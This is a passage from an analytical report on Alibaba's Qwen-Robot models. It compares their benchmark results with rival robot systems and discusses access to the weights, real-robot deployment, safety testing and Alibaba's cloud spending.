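Researchers could use several newer benchmarks to check Alibaba's results in other conditions. One of the most active, *RoboDojo* (2026), combines simulated and real-robot tests. Eight of its tasks require a model to apply skills from its training to new goals, much like the unfamiliar conditions the Qwen team prefers.

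齐 (2026) reported in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* that Dexmal had taken first place on RoboDojo by the end of August. A month later Simate led, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026). Simate had improved its model with an automated research system in which people and software shared the work. RoboDojo's tasks differ from Table30's, so neither result shows that Dexmal or Simate had overtaken Qwen-RobotManip, but a first place in this field may last only a few weeks.

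RoboDojo also supports one part of Alibaba's results by showing that π0.5's low score on Table30 is not unique to that benchmark. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 17.06% of the time on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks, compared with 4.71% for InternVLA-A1 and 3.53% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. π0.5 completed three quarters of the task in 38.82% of its attempts, more than twice as often as it finished.

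The system described in *HexaShell* (2026), which lets an AI agent control a robot by writing code, did much better on RoboDojo. It succeeded in 857 of 1,260 attempts (68.0%), and in 1,054 (83.7%) when the agent could also use a set of skills. Its developers ran no other systems and warn that comparisons with published scores aren't exact. Still, the result suggests that Qwen-RobotManip's strongest competition may not come only from other VLAs.

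*AR-WAM* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) also relies on an agent to handle language. Its model has 0.5 billion parameters, about an eighth the size of Qwen-RobotManip's larger network. The model takes no written instructions. Instead, the agent draws a box around the object, such as a mug, and chooses a basic skill, such as picking up. AR-WAM averaged 85.7% across RoboTwin's tidy and varied scenes, the highest score in its developers' comparison.

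In the Qwen team's tests, Qwen-RobotManip scored 93.4% in RoboTwin's easy mode and 92.5% in its hard mode, which is higher than AR-WAM's result. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because AR-WAM gets the object's location from the agent, and RoboTwin scores also depend on the model's training data. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), which presents another later model, notes that the official leaderboard lists the evaluation protocol with each score for this reason.

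### Why few outsiders have tested Qwen-RobotManip

Qwen-RobotManip's weights are not public, so outsiders have had little chance to repeat Alibaba's tests. *DeepInsight II* (2026) reports reruns of other models on LIBERO-Plus and RoboCasa365, two of the benchmarks on which Alibaba claims a lead. The reruns used only models that the original developers or the benchmark's organisers had released, from the π, OpenVLA, StarVLA, Diffusion Policy and GR00T families.

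Later comparisons can also leave out closed models. The main tables for GigaBrain-0.7 cover "representative publicly available methods", and the full leaderboards, with the other submissions, are in an appendix. Limiting the main tables to public methods makes the comparison easier to repeat, but someone who reads only those tables can't tell whether a closed model did better.

*X2Real* (2026) tested four models on simulated tabletop tasks: π0.5, Nvidia's DreamZero and two from its developers. It doesn't give a score for Qwen-RobotManip, but it supports the Qwen team's argument about how to test robot models. One of the developers' models succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

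A contest in Shanghai in November 2026 tested how well a model works when people other than its developers use it, which leaderboards and developers' reports cannot show. Ant Group's robotics unit gave 15 teams its open model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, and 48 hours to get it working on a CobotMagic, the robot the Qwen team used for its best results. The tasks were picking up fruit and vegetables, putting cosmetics in a clear box, and sweeping rubbish off a table with two arms.

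According to 智东西, the organisers supplied 647 demonstrations, but these left out some of the objects on the table, such as star fruit and green peppers, so the teams had to record their own. One team added more than 100 demonstrations that didn't match the test well, and it never beat its first-round score. Some contestants had never used a real robot. Nobody outside Alibaba can hold a similar contest with Qwen-RobotManip until the company releases the weights or gives outsiders another way to fine-tune it.

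### A navigation rival with one camera

In July 2026, the French company Mistral presented an 8-billion-parameter navigation model in *Robostral Navigate* (2026). The model uses a single ordinary camera, and Mistral tested it on the same two direction-following tests, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, in the same unfamiliar buildings. The table shows success rates and SPL, which also accounts for route length, as percentages.

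| Model | Cameras | R2R-CE success | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE success | RxR-CE SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robostral Navigate | One | 77.4 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen-RobotNav 8B | One | 65.7 | 59.6 | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav 8B | All round | 72.1 | 66.6 | 76.5 | 65.7 |

On R2R-CE, Robostral Navigate beat Qwen-RobotNav's best single-camera result (66.9%, from the 4B version) by 10.5 points and its best result with all-round cameras by 5.3 points. Robostral Navigate also took more direct routes.

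On RxR-CE, where the directions are longer, the leading model depends on the cameras used. With one camera each, Robostral Navigate led by 1.7 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With all-round cameras, Qwen-RobotNav succeeded slightly more often but took less direct routes. Mistral calls Robostral Navigate's 75.1% a new state of the art, but the table in its own paper lists Qwen-RobotNav at 76.5%. The claim holds among models with one camera, and for SPL.

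The comparison may also be slightly uneven. Robostral Navigate chooses a point for the robot to reach, and in these tests the simulator's pathfinding program moved the robot there. On a real robot, a second network with 121 million parameters has to plan that movement and avoid obstacles. The scores therefore measure how well the model chooses where to go, and they are directly comparable with Qwen-RobotNav's only if its tests also used such a pathfinding program.

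Robostral Navigate picks its target by pointing at a place in the camera image. If told to go through the door on the left, the model gives the image coordinates of a spot in the doorway and the direction the robot should face on arrival. Qwen-RobotNav instead gives waypoints as distances from the robot. Mistral argues that pointing works better across different cameras and robots, because the same pixel marks the doorway whether it is 2 metres away or 5. When the target is out of view, such as behind the robot, Robostral Navigate uses distances and angles instead.

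Two differences in training may matter more. Mistral generated about 2.4 million simulated trips in 350,000 scenes, whereas Qwen-RobotNav's examples of following directions came from about 30,000 trips. Mistral also had its model practise in the simulator after learning from the recorded trips. This stage used 35,000 tasks on which the model had not reliably reached the goal, and added about 4% to its success rate.

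The practice stage rewarded the model according to its distance *d* from the goal, in metres, at the end of a trip:

reward = −max(2, *d*)

A trip that ends 5 metres from the goal scores −5. Trips that end 2 metres and 1 metre away both score −2, so moving closer than 2 metres doesn't raise the score, which encourages the model to stop. This addresses one of Qwen-RobotNav's weaknesses, reaching the goal and then stopping somewhere else. Robostral Navigate did this on about 4% of its R2R-CE trips, compared with about 6% for Qwen-RobotNav with all-round cameras.

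These results cover only following directions, and Robostral Navigate's paper doesn't compare the two models on following people, driving or searching for objects. Alibaba can still claim that Qwen-RobotNav handles an unusually wide range of tasks for one navigation model, but the model no longer has the highest score on R2R-CE.

### Outside tests of world models

WorldArena is the closest equivalent to RoboChallenge for world models. Its founders include Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, and one track of its competition ranks models by how useful their videos are for training robots. WoW, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, was temporarily first on that track in early June 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026).

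Qwen-RobotWorld scored higher than WoW on the Qwen team's video benchmarks. Entering Qwen-RobotWorld in this track would show whether it also produces better training data than WoW.

### Rivals missing from Alibaba's comparisons

The benchmark tables in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* include no Physical Intelligence model newer than π0.5, although the company had announced π0.6 in November 2025, and none of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models. The likely reason is closed access. Physical Intelligence had published the weights of π0.5 but announced π0.6 without releasing its weights, and Google DeepMind initially gave only selected partners access to the version of Gemini Robotics 1.5 that controls robots. The Qwen team couldn't have fine-tuned either model on its benchmarks without the owner's help.

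This explains the gaps but also limits the "industry-leading" claim, which suggests a comparison with the whole industry. Two of the companies most likely to be ahead of Alibaba are represented by an older model or not at all. RoboChallenge could fill part of the gap, because Alibaba's entry shows that a company can compete there without publishing its weights.

Nvidia is better represented. In the Qwen team's tests, GR00T N1.7 succeeded 20.7% of the time in altered scenes, compared with 62.6% for Qwen-RobotManip, and scored 16.6% on following instructions, compared with 72.2%. GR00T may be fairly easy to beat, though. In the first group of results on Nvidia's leaderboard for its own RoboLab benchmark, the previous version, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 42 of 420 attempts, while another Nvidia model, Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, succeeded in 112.

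The manipulation tables also leave out DreamZero, the Nvidia model that predicts video and robot commands together. It seems to have been available for testing, since *X2Real* reports results for it. DreamZero succeeded in only 4.85% of those attempts in familiar conditions, so including it might not have changed Alibaba's lead.

The Qwen team compared Qwen-RobotWorld with Google's Veo 3 but not Veo 3.1, which had been out since October 2025. Lack of access doesn't explain this omission either, since WorldArena's researchers were able to test Veo 3.1. Veo 3 already beat Qwen-RobotWorld on WorldModelBench, and Veo 3.1 might have widened that gap, though probably not in predicting robot movements, where it did poorly in WorldArena's tests.

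## Why three models and not one?

In May 2026, a month before it launched the suite, the Qwen team published Qwen-VLA, a single model that controls robot arms and also navigates. Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav score higher on the tests they share with it, but they also had more specialized training, so the scores don't show which design is better. The team doesn't appear to have shown all three Qwen-Robot models working together on one task.

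### One network for arms and wheels

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) argues that manipulation and navigation are versions of the same problem. In both, a model takes in images, an instruction and a description of the robot, and predicts a sequence of movements.

Like Qwen-RobotManip, Qwen-VLA starts from Qwen3.5-4B. It adds a diffusion transformer with about 1.15 billion parameters and outputs a grid of numbers with one row for each future moment. For an arm, a row might contain the gripper's displacement, its rotation and how far it should open. For a mobile robot, a row contains two coordinates of displacement and a change of heading. These numbers fill the first places in the row, and zeros fill the rest.

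The first number can therefore mean a gripper's movement on one robot and the whole robot's movement on another. A written prompt resolves the ambiguity by specifying the robot, its arms, the control frequency and the number of movements to predict. Qwen-RobotManip instead gives every quantity a fixed place.

The team first trained the diffusion transformer to produce movements from text alone. An instruction such as "pick up the red cup" is short, but the movement it describes may take hundreds of numbers to specify. The team wanted the network to learn to turn instructions into movements before it had to deal with images. On Simpler-WidowX, a simulated test with one arm, this stage raised the success rate from 60.9% to 71.1%.

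The team then trained the whole model on a mixture of data that was 74.2% robot manipulation and 7.5% navigation. The rest was human demonstrations, simulated movements, and images and text. After fine-tuning, the team trained the model by trial and error in one simulator. This raised its score there by 2.9 points and changed its other manipulation scores by less than a point.

The team also fine-tuned a version for a real ALOHA robot. It succeeded 83.6% of the time on familiar tasks and 76.9% in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 71.6% and 41.5% for π0.5. On DOMINO, a simulated test with moving objects, the general version succeeded only 26.6% of the time, but this was the best result in the team's comparison, which included models fine-tuned on moving objects.

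### Results on the tests they share

The table shows success rates in percent. The results for Qwen-RobotNav are from its 4B version with one camera, since the models in Qwen-VLA's navigation comparison also use one camera.

| Test | Qwen-VLA | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.9 | 99.1 (Qwen-RobotManip) |
| RoboTwin, easy mode | 86.1 | 93.4 (Qwen-RobotManip) |
| RoboTwin, hard mode | 87.2 | 92.5 (Qwen-RobotManip) |
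| R2R-CE | 57.5 | 66.9 (Qwen-RobotNav) |
| RxR-CE | 59.6 | 71.3 (Qwen-RobotNav) |

The Qwen-VLA summary gives a higher R2R figure, 69.0%, but this counts every trip on which the robot came close enough to the goal, even if it then stopped somewhere else. Qwen-RobotNav scored 73.6% on the same measure.

The team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip separately for each benchmark, while a single Qwen-VLA model was used for all of them. This probably explains much of the gap in manipulation. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, even without robot pretraining, Qwen-RobotManip scored 98.2% on LIBERO and 88.7% and 88.4% on RoboTwin, slightly ahead of Qwen-VLA each time. The team considers both benchmarks too easy to be informative.

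The navigation gap is too large to be chance, but Qwen-RobotNav had far more navigation training. A fair comparison would train one joint model and two separate models on the same data, and the team doesn't report one. The real-robot trials don't provide a fair comparison either. Both projects used an ALOHA robot, but π0.5 succeeded on the familiar tasks 71.6% of the time in one set of trials and 42.9% in the other, so the conditions clearly differed.

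### The closest thing to an explanation

The introductions to the manipulation and navigation reports don't name Qwen-VLA, although people from both projects contributed to it. They include Jiazhao Zhang and Gengze Zhou, project leads on Qwen-RobotNav, and Anzhe Chen, a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip.

The limitations section of *Qwen-VLA* offers the best clue. It reports that training one model on language, navigation and action involves trade-offs, and that training focused on action can slightly worsen navigation and general image understanding. It lists "modular specialization" among the possible remedies. The three-model suite fits that description, but the team doesn't give this as its reason for building the suite. The paper also suggests that a future Qwen-VLA could predict images along with actions, so the team was still open to combining more abilities in one model.

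The team's experiments partly support the idea that a shared network learns more. Adding images and text to the robot data raised the success rate from 51.1% to 56.0% on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, and from 81.8% to 86.4% on RoboTwin. Training on two different robots together worked about as well as training on each alone. The team didn't test whether navigation data makes a model better at grasping.

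One example hints that training on a mixture of data might help a robot carry out uncommon instructions. The team told the arm to "approach" a pair of sunglasses, an action that hardly ever appears in the manipulation data, and the arm moved toward them. The team credits the mixture of image, manipulation and navigation data, but a single example can't show which part of the mixture mattered.

### Nvidia adds prediction to the same network

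Unlike Qwen-RobotWorld, Qwen-VLA doesn't predict the results of actions. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a family of models that reason about images, generate video and output robot movements. In the paper's example, a home robot that uses separate models to clear a dinner table needs one to find the dishes and make a plan, another to move the arm, and a third to simulate the result. Nvidia calls this "suboptimal and computationally wasteful".

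Each layer of Cosmos 3 has two sets of weights. The reasoning set processes text and images and produces text, like an ordinary vision-language model. The generation set turns noise into video, sound or movement. It can use the reasoning set's tokens, but no information flows back, which protects the model's ability to produce text.

This design, one of the main alternatives to Alibaba's, doubles the number of parameters. Nvidia built the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Nano from the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Super from the 32-billion-parameter version.

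Cosmos 3 places a movement between each pair of neighbouring video steps. By changing which parts start as noise, the same network can do three jobs:

| Job | What the model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a result | The scene and the movements | Video |
| Work out what the robot did | Video | The movements |
| Control a robot | The scene and an instruction | The movements and video |

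Cosmos 3 receives movements as numbers for the change in position, the rotation and the gripper's opening, so its input includes small differences between grasps that a sentence given to Qwen-RobotWorld might leave out.

In Nvidia's tests, a version of Cosmos3-Nano scored 39.7 at controlling a robot, against 28.1 for π0.5. Versions of Nano and Super scored 25.5 and 26.0 at predicting video from a robot's commands, against 23.0 for Ctrl-World. Nvidia's overview doesn't include any of the Qwen-Robot models.

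All three Cosmos scores come from copies that Nvidia trained further for each task. The robot-control copy, for example, was also trained on DROID. Nvidia also released separate copies for making still images and for turning a picture into video. The design is unified, but a developer who wants the best results on several tasks may still have to run several sets of weights.

### A case for a single robot brain

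*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), published three weeks after Alibaba's launch, presents an 8-billion-parameter model for perception, planning, navigation, manipulation and checking the robot's own progress. The paper argues that systems made of several models can handle complex tasks but never learn a shared understanding of space. Finding a mug, driving to it and grasping it all depend on knowing where things are, so the paper proposes a single network that learns this once and uses it for every task.

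In a table comparing robot systems, the developers credit the Qwen-Robot models with navigation and manipulation, but give them crosses for object perception, spatial understanding and progress monitoring. This seems harsh, because Qwen-RobotNav can find named objects in unfamiliar buildings, and its planner receives a record of whether each search succeeded. However, the developers note that a cross can also mean that public materials don't clearly demonstrate an ability.

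Training one network for many jobs can make it worse at some of them. To avoid this, the ACE-Brain team builds its unified model from separately trained specialists. The team first trains a model in general spatial understanding, then trains specialist copies of it. It merges the copies by combining the changes that specialist training made to each one's weights, then briefly fine-tunes the result to restore abilities that the merger weakened.

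ACE-Brain-0.5 beat its predecessor on 14 of 18 tests of perception and of locating objects. Its developers claim only "competitive" navigation and manipulation, which is weak support for the idea that sharing a network makes a robot better at moving.

### What each design makes easier

Separate models let a developer choose a size for each job. A navigation model with 4 billion parameters can run on the robot, while a 27-billion-parameter video model can stay in a data centre and run only when someone needs training data. When Cosmos 3 controls a robot, by contrast, it generates video of the result along with the movements, which uses extra computation if the robot needs only the movements.

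Separate models are also easier to replace and test. The planner and Qwen-RobotNav exchange information in ordinary language, which the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* says keeps the system "modular and extensible". The team switched to a newer planner without retraining the navigation model. Retraining a unified model to follow directions better may also change how it grasps objects, so the developer has to test everything again.

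The strongest argument for one model is that instructions in words leave out information. Suppose the robot passes the far side of a table on its way to a mug, and its camera records the handle pointing toward the wall. A planner might then send Qwen-RobotManip only the instruction "pick up the mug". The arm's cameras would show the mug but perhaps not the handle. Alibaba's planner can look up saved images from the drive, which helps if it identifies when they are needed. A single network with a long enough memory could use the earlier view directly.

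Where the robot stops also matters. In direction-following tests, Qwen-RobotNav succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, which is too far for most arms to reach a mug. A model that learned driving and grasping together could learn to stop within reach and on the right side of the table. Qwen-VLA doesn't demonstrate this, because it tests navigation and manipulation separately.

Qwen-RobotManip may not need a navigation model over short distances. With EBench's wheeled robot, it succeeded in 56.5% of simple pick-and-place tasks and 29.9% of long ones. Its movement format also includes fields for a mobile base, so the model has no built-in strict division between driving and grasping.

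### Have the three models worked together?

The closest demonstrations involve only a planner and Qwen-RobotNav, as in the search for the green umbrella, so they don't test the handover from driving to grasping. The team reports no experiment in which Qwen-RobotWorld previews actions for Qwen-RobotManip or supplies its training videos.

The models' separate scores give only a rough idea of how often they would complete an errand together. Suppose Qwen-RobotNav finds the mug 75.6% of the time, its best result on HM3D, and Qwen-RobotManip picks it up 62.6% of the time, its result in RoboTwin's altered scenes. If the failures were independent, the robot would complete both steps about 47% of the time. The true rate could be lower if the robot often stops in a bad position for grasping, or higher if the planner detects failures and triggers another attempt.

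## What does it take to run the suite on a real robot, and who does?

Running Qwen-RobotManip or Qwen-RobotNav requires access through Alibaba, because the company hasn't published either model's weights. The Qwen team has shown both models working on real robots, but no named customer appears to have reported using them. The team measured Qwen-RobotNav's falls, collisions and driving errors in simulators, but it reports no safety tests for Qwen-RobotManip.

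### What outsiders can download

The technical reports for these two models link to GitHub repositories. In reading notes from 9 August 2026, a robotics developer writes that the Qwen-RobotManip repository contains only documentation, with no code, data or weights. The developer quotes a statement in its introductory file that there is "currently no plan to release the model weights" for either model.

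The notes contain at least one mistake, since they say the team never tested the value of its synthetic training data, which it did. But they are less likely to have misreported a direct quotation, and in October *REKI*'s list of models without public weights was consistent with the quotation. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, however, had announced the release of both variants.

| Model | Repository | Weights | Main sources of training data |
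|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | GitHub, documentation only in August | No plan to release in August | Public robot recordings and videos of people; some private images and text |
| Qwen-RobotNav | GitHub | No plan to release in August | Mostly simulated trips and public driving data |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | None linked on the report's first page | No known release | Public video collections; Alibaba's own ALOHA recordings |

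Without released weights, businesses have no model licence to check. According to the notes, the Qwen-RobotManip report has a Creative Commons licence, which lets people reuse its text and figures with credit but doesn't cover the model.

Someone searching for a download may find the similarly named MiniCPM-RobotManip from OpenBMB on Hugging Face, but it isn't part of Alibaba's suite.

### Could someone rebuild Qwen-RobotManip?

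An outsider could start from the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B, which other researchers have already used for robot models. The nine collections of robot recordings are also open. An outsider would have more trouble matching the data that Alibaba made from those recordings and other sources.

Qwen-RobotManip's training data comes to about 38,100 hours, but about 24,800 of those hours are altered copies of 1,933 hours of video of people using their hands. The team made the copies in four steps:

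1. Software tracks the hand and turns it into a gripper. One finger of the gripper is the thumb, and the other is a point between the index and middle fingertips, weighted 70% towards the index finger. If those fingertips are 6 and 8 centimetres from the thumb along a straight line, the gripper opens 6.6 centimetres.
2. Other software erases the person's arm and fills in the background.
3. A search finds a place for the robot's base from which its arm can reach as much of the movement as possible.
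4. A simulator draws the arm, using estimated distances to decide which objects should hide it.

The team repeated this for 15 pairs of robot arms. It also slowed the movements by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move their hands faster than operators usually move robots.

Skipping this work would probably reduce performance less than you might expect from the number of hours. In a smaller training run, a model trained without any human data succeeded in 54.7% of attempts in RoboTwin's altered scenes. Adding the original videos made almost no difference (55.0%), while adding the robot versions raised the rate to 58.7%.

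The ordinary images and text may be harder to do without. Leaving them out of pretraining lowered the success rate on the same kind of test from 62.6% to 54.4%. The roughly 28 million image and text examples include proprietary material. Alibaba advertises that it collected no proprietary data for the model, but this is true only of the movement data. Public collections could replace some of the proprietary material, though nobody outside Alibaba can tell how well.

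### Cameras and demonstrations

A workshop that gets access to the model and wants an arm to pick up mugs first has to choose between controlling the arm's joints and controlling the gripper's movement.

Controlling the gripper along the camera's axes requires a calibrated camera during both training and use. Calibration measures how the lens maps the scene onto the image, which determines how wide an angle each pixel covers. It also measures where the camera is and which way it points. Someone typically makes both measurements by photographing a printed pattern from several positions, and has to repeat the second if the camera gets knocked.

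A workshop without these measurements can use joint control or movements relative to the robot's base instead. In RoboTwin's altered scenes, the standard model succeeded 62.6% of the time with joint control and 60.8% with gripper control. A workshop that always uses the same arm may therefore gain little from the camera-based method.

The workshop also needs demonstrations. In the team's trials, 20 per task were usually too few, while the good results on CobotMagic came after 22.9 hours of recordings. The team trains one model on all the tasks together, so a new task needs more demonstrations but not a separate model. Fine-tuning takes fewer chips and training steps than pretraining, but a workshop without the weights can't do it on its own.

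### Moving while the server calculates

In the team's trials, Qwen-RobotManip ran on a remote server. The robot sent its camera images over WiFi and received sequences of actions in return. The robot therefore doesn't need a powerful onboard computer, but its every movement depends on the network. The team doesn't explain what the arm does if the connection drops.

To hide the delay, the team used Real-Time Chunking, a method from researchers at Physical Intelligence. The server calculates the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

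For example, suppose a chunk lasts 1 second, and it takes 0.2 seconds to send the images, calculate the next chunk and return it. A robot that waited for each chunk to finish before sending new images would stop for 0.2 seconds after every second of movement. With Real-Time Chunking, it sends the images after 0.8 seconds and keeps moving, so the next chunk arrives as the current one ends. The method treats the movements during those 0.2 seconds as fixed and generates later movements that continue from them. Otherwise the arm might jerk where the two chunks meet.

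This keeps the arm moving but doesn't make it react quickly. If the mug slips at 0.85 seconds, just after the robot has sent its images, the robot won't send images showing the slip until 1.8 seconds. The corrected movement starts at 2.0 seconds, 1.15 seconds after the slip, while a mug dropped from 20 centimetres hits the table in about 0.2 seconds.

The robot could send images more often and discard the rest of each old chunk, but the reaction would still take at least 0.2 seconds. The team doesn't report the delay for Qwen-RobotManip, so these times are only examples, but they show why the team considers the model less suited to tasks that need a reaction in under a second. The model can still pick up a dropped object and try again, as it did in RoboChallenge, because the object usually stays where it landed.

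### Where the 196 milliseconds come from

The 196-millisecond response time is the average for Qwen-RobotNav's 4B version on the Go2, with the model running on a remote server. It comes from a separate measurement in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, not from the exhibition-hall walk or the search for the umbrella.

The team ran the slightly slower onboard version on a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. To make the model fast enough, they stored its numbers in 8 bits each and used TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks. At 8 bits, 4 billion parameters take about 4 gigabytes, half as much as in the more common 16-bit format.

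At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the robot covers about 20 centimetres during one prediction. It can keep following its previous waypoints in the meantime, so the delay matters less in an empty corridor than when a person steps in front of the robot.

The figure excludes the time that the planner, Qwen3.6-Plus, takes to choose each next step, so it doesn't cover a whole errand. The umbrella search took at least 21 planner turns. The figure also doesn't apply to Qwen-RobotManip, which has a different network and produces movements differently.

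Qwen-RobotWorld is a poor fit for a robot's onboard computer. Its 27 billion parameters would take up about 54 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit format, and generating video would require more. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* says the model needs adapting to each of its proposed uses.

### Announced pilots and actual use

The June announcement of pilots with selected cloud customers doesn't include how many robots were involved, what they did or how often they failed. Since then, no named customer appears to have publicly described using the models, and there appears to be no public account of robots doing regular work with any of the three.

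Jungco wrote at launch that the technology was still in its early stages and "could reshape" warehouses, factories and service robots. In its post on Qwen-RobotManip, Alibaba Cloud also calls embodied intelligence "still at an early stage" and lists long tasks, recovery from failures and interaction with people among the remaining challenges. Alibaba Cloud doesn't name any customers in the post.

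The robot makers named in the technical reports helped with research. AgileX supported the manipulation project with hardware, and Unitree provided the Go2 robot. The National Pilot Base for Embodied Intelligence Applications supplied a test site and equipment for both projects. This support doesn't show that AgileX or Unitree sells robots that run Alibaba's models.

One of Alibaba's demonstrations is closer to everyday use than a fixed list of tasks, because the robot can't prepare for a particular task. Qwen-Omni, an Alibaba model that handles speech and images, generates a spoken task from images of the table and checks whether Qwen-RobotManip completes it. Alibaba's post shows selected videos and doesn't give a success rate.

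Even in RoboChallenge, the best outside evidence, the arms repeated set tasks in a test room. A business would learn more from a pilot that reported hours of operation and how often a person had to step in.

### Safety tests

The Qwen team tested Qwen-RobotNav on several simulated benchmarks that record dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The figures in the table are percentages.

| What went wrong | 4B | 8B | Rival with the lowest rate among those compared earlier |
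|---|---|---|---|
| Collided while following a person | 6.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 (TrackVLA) |
| Fell while following directions | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 (InternVLA-N1) |
| Caused a close encounter while driving | 22 | 22 | 4 (Alpamayo-R1-10B) |
| Left the road while driving | 34 | 27 | 16 (Alpamayo-R1-10B) |

Qwen-RobotNav did worse than the rival in every row.

NAVSIM, the other driving test, includes three safety scores out of 100. When the 4B version wasn't given the car's recent path, its score fell from 99.8 to 96.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions, from 98.5 to 89.0 for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, and from 97.5 to 90.9 for staying on the road surface. A fault in the car's measurement of its own movement could make the model's driving less safe, even with all the cameras working.

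For its walks with real robots, the team doesn't report how often the robot touched something, fell or needed help.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* contains no safety tests. The team doesn't measure how hard the arm presses, how often it hits the table or a person, or whether it stops when someone reaches into its path. Success rates don't measure safety, because a robot can knock over a glass and still put a mug in the right place.

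The model also receives no force or touch data, so limits on force have to come from the arm's own controller or from separate sensors. Some arms, including the Franka, can stop when they detect unexpected resistance, but only if the operator has set this up properly.

Neither report includes a test of whether the models refuse dangerous instructions. A chatbot can refuse such a request, but Qwen-RobotManip outputs a movement whatever the instruction is. Any safety training Qwen3.5-4B received may not carry over, because the action expert uses that model's internal numbers, not its written answers.

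The planner receives the whole request, so it could refuse a dangerous task before calling the robot models. A dangerous task can consist of harmless steps. "Pick up the bottle" and "pour it into the glass" are ordinary instructions unless the bottle contains bleach, and the arm model may never receive that information. The team tested the planner on finding things and answering questions, but not on recognising dangerous requests like this.

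Qwen-RobotWorld generates videos rather than controlling a robot, so the risk comes from how people use the videos. The team presents world models partly as a way to avoid the dangers of training robots in the real world. But none of the four benchmarks it used to evaluate the model measures whether a robot trained or tested with the videos would behave safely around people.

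## Why is Alibaba building robot models, and how do they fit China's plans?

Alibaba probably expects robot models to bring in cloud customers, because its cloud business makes a profit and its AI labs lose money. It hasn't disclosed how much it spends on robotics. China's government wants embodied AI to become a major industry and supports it with investment funds, test sites and training data. But it has warned that too many companies are making similar robots.

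### How a robot model could sell cloud computing

Alibaba rents out computing power from its data centres, designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, and develops the Qwen models. Alibaba says that owning all three lets it offer AI services to outside customers at low cost. According to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, chief executive Eddie Wu said in March 2026 that stronger models make the company's other AI products more attractive. By February, T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips, and more than 60% of those in use served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud.

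Giving models away can also bring in cloud customers. In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 30 Nvidia H100 chips. Most companies don't own that much hardware, so they would have to rent it from Alibaba or another provider. Others, such as Nvidia, which built Cosmos 3 from the open Qwen3-VL, have plenty of their own chips.

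This strategy works less well for a robot model with 4 billion parameters, which can run on a computer inside the robot. That may be one reason Alibaba hasn't released the weights of Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav. It can't be the only reason, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5-4B, the similarly small model that Qwen-RobotManip is built on.

A company using the suite through Alibaba's cloud could pay for fine-tuning, running the arm model on a remote server, the planner's decisions and video generation. Training would bring in little, since the whole run for the larger Qwen-RobotNav would cost only about $8,400. Alibaba would earn more from companies whose robots work every day.

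A robot that kept one $3-an-hour chip busy for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, would bring Alibaba $6,000 a year. Alibaba's cloud and chip business had revenue of about $9 billion in the September quarter of 2026. Adding 1% to its annual revenue would take about 60,000 such robots. The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers worldwide shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Ordinary robot arms are far more common, but several could share a chip, so each could bring in less.

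Robot developers are a more immediate source of income because they need computing power to train their models even if they haven't sold a robot. In its September-quarter results, Alibaba listed embodied AI among the industries whose customers were expanding their use of its cloud, along with the internet, cars, finance and biotechnology, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元*. It didn't give the revenue from each industry.

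Alibaba could also use the Qwen-Robot models in its own businesses. It runs a supermarket chain, Freshippo, and a logistics company, Cainiao, which both pick, pack and move goods. There appears to be no public account of either using the models.

### What Alibaba spends on AI

In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan (about $56 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent on them in the previous decade (饶, 2026). By November 2025, Wu was suggesting that the total could rise because demand was growing faster than Alibaba could install servers (Sun, 2025).

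The table shows Alibaba's two most recent quarters, in billions of yuan. The June figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and the September figures come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on the results, *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

| | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Growth in that revenue over a year | 45% | 53% |
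| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Adjusted operating profit, cloud and chips | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Adjusted operating loss, AI labs and apps | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Alibaba's capital spending in these two quarters was about 118 billion yuan, almost twice the pace of the three-year plan, which averages about 32 billion yuan a quarter. The comparison is rough because capital spending also includes things other than AI, and part of the increase reflects higher prices for chip components.

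王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, contrasted the September quarter's spending with the 35 billion yuan Alibaba had spent a year earlier on a food delivery price war. Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, spent 65.1 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than Alibaba.

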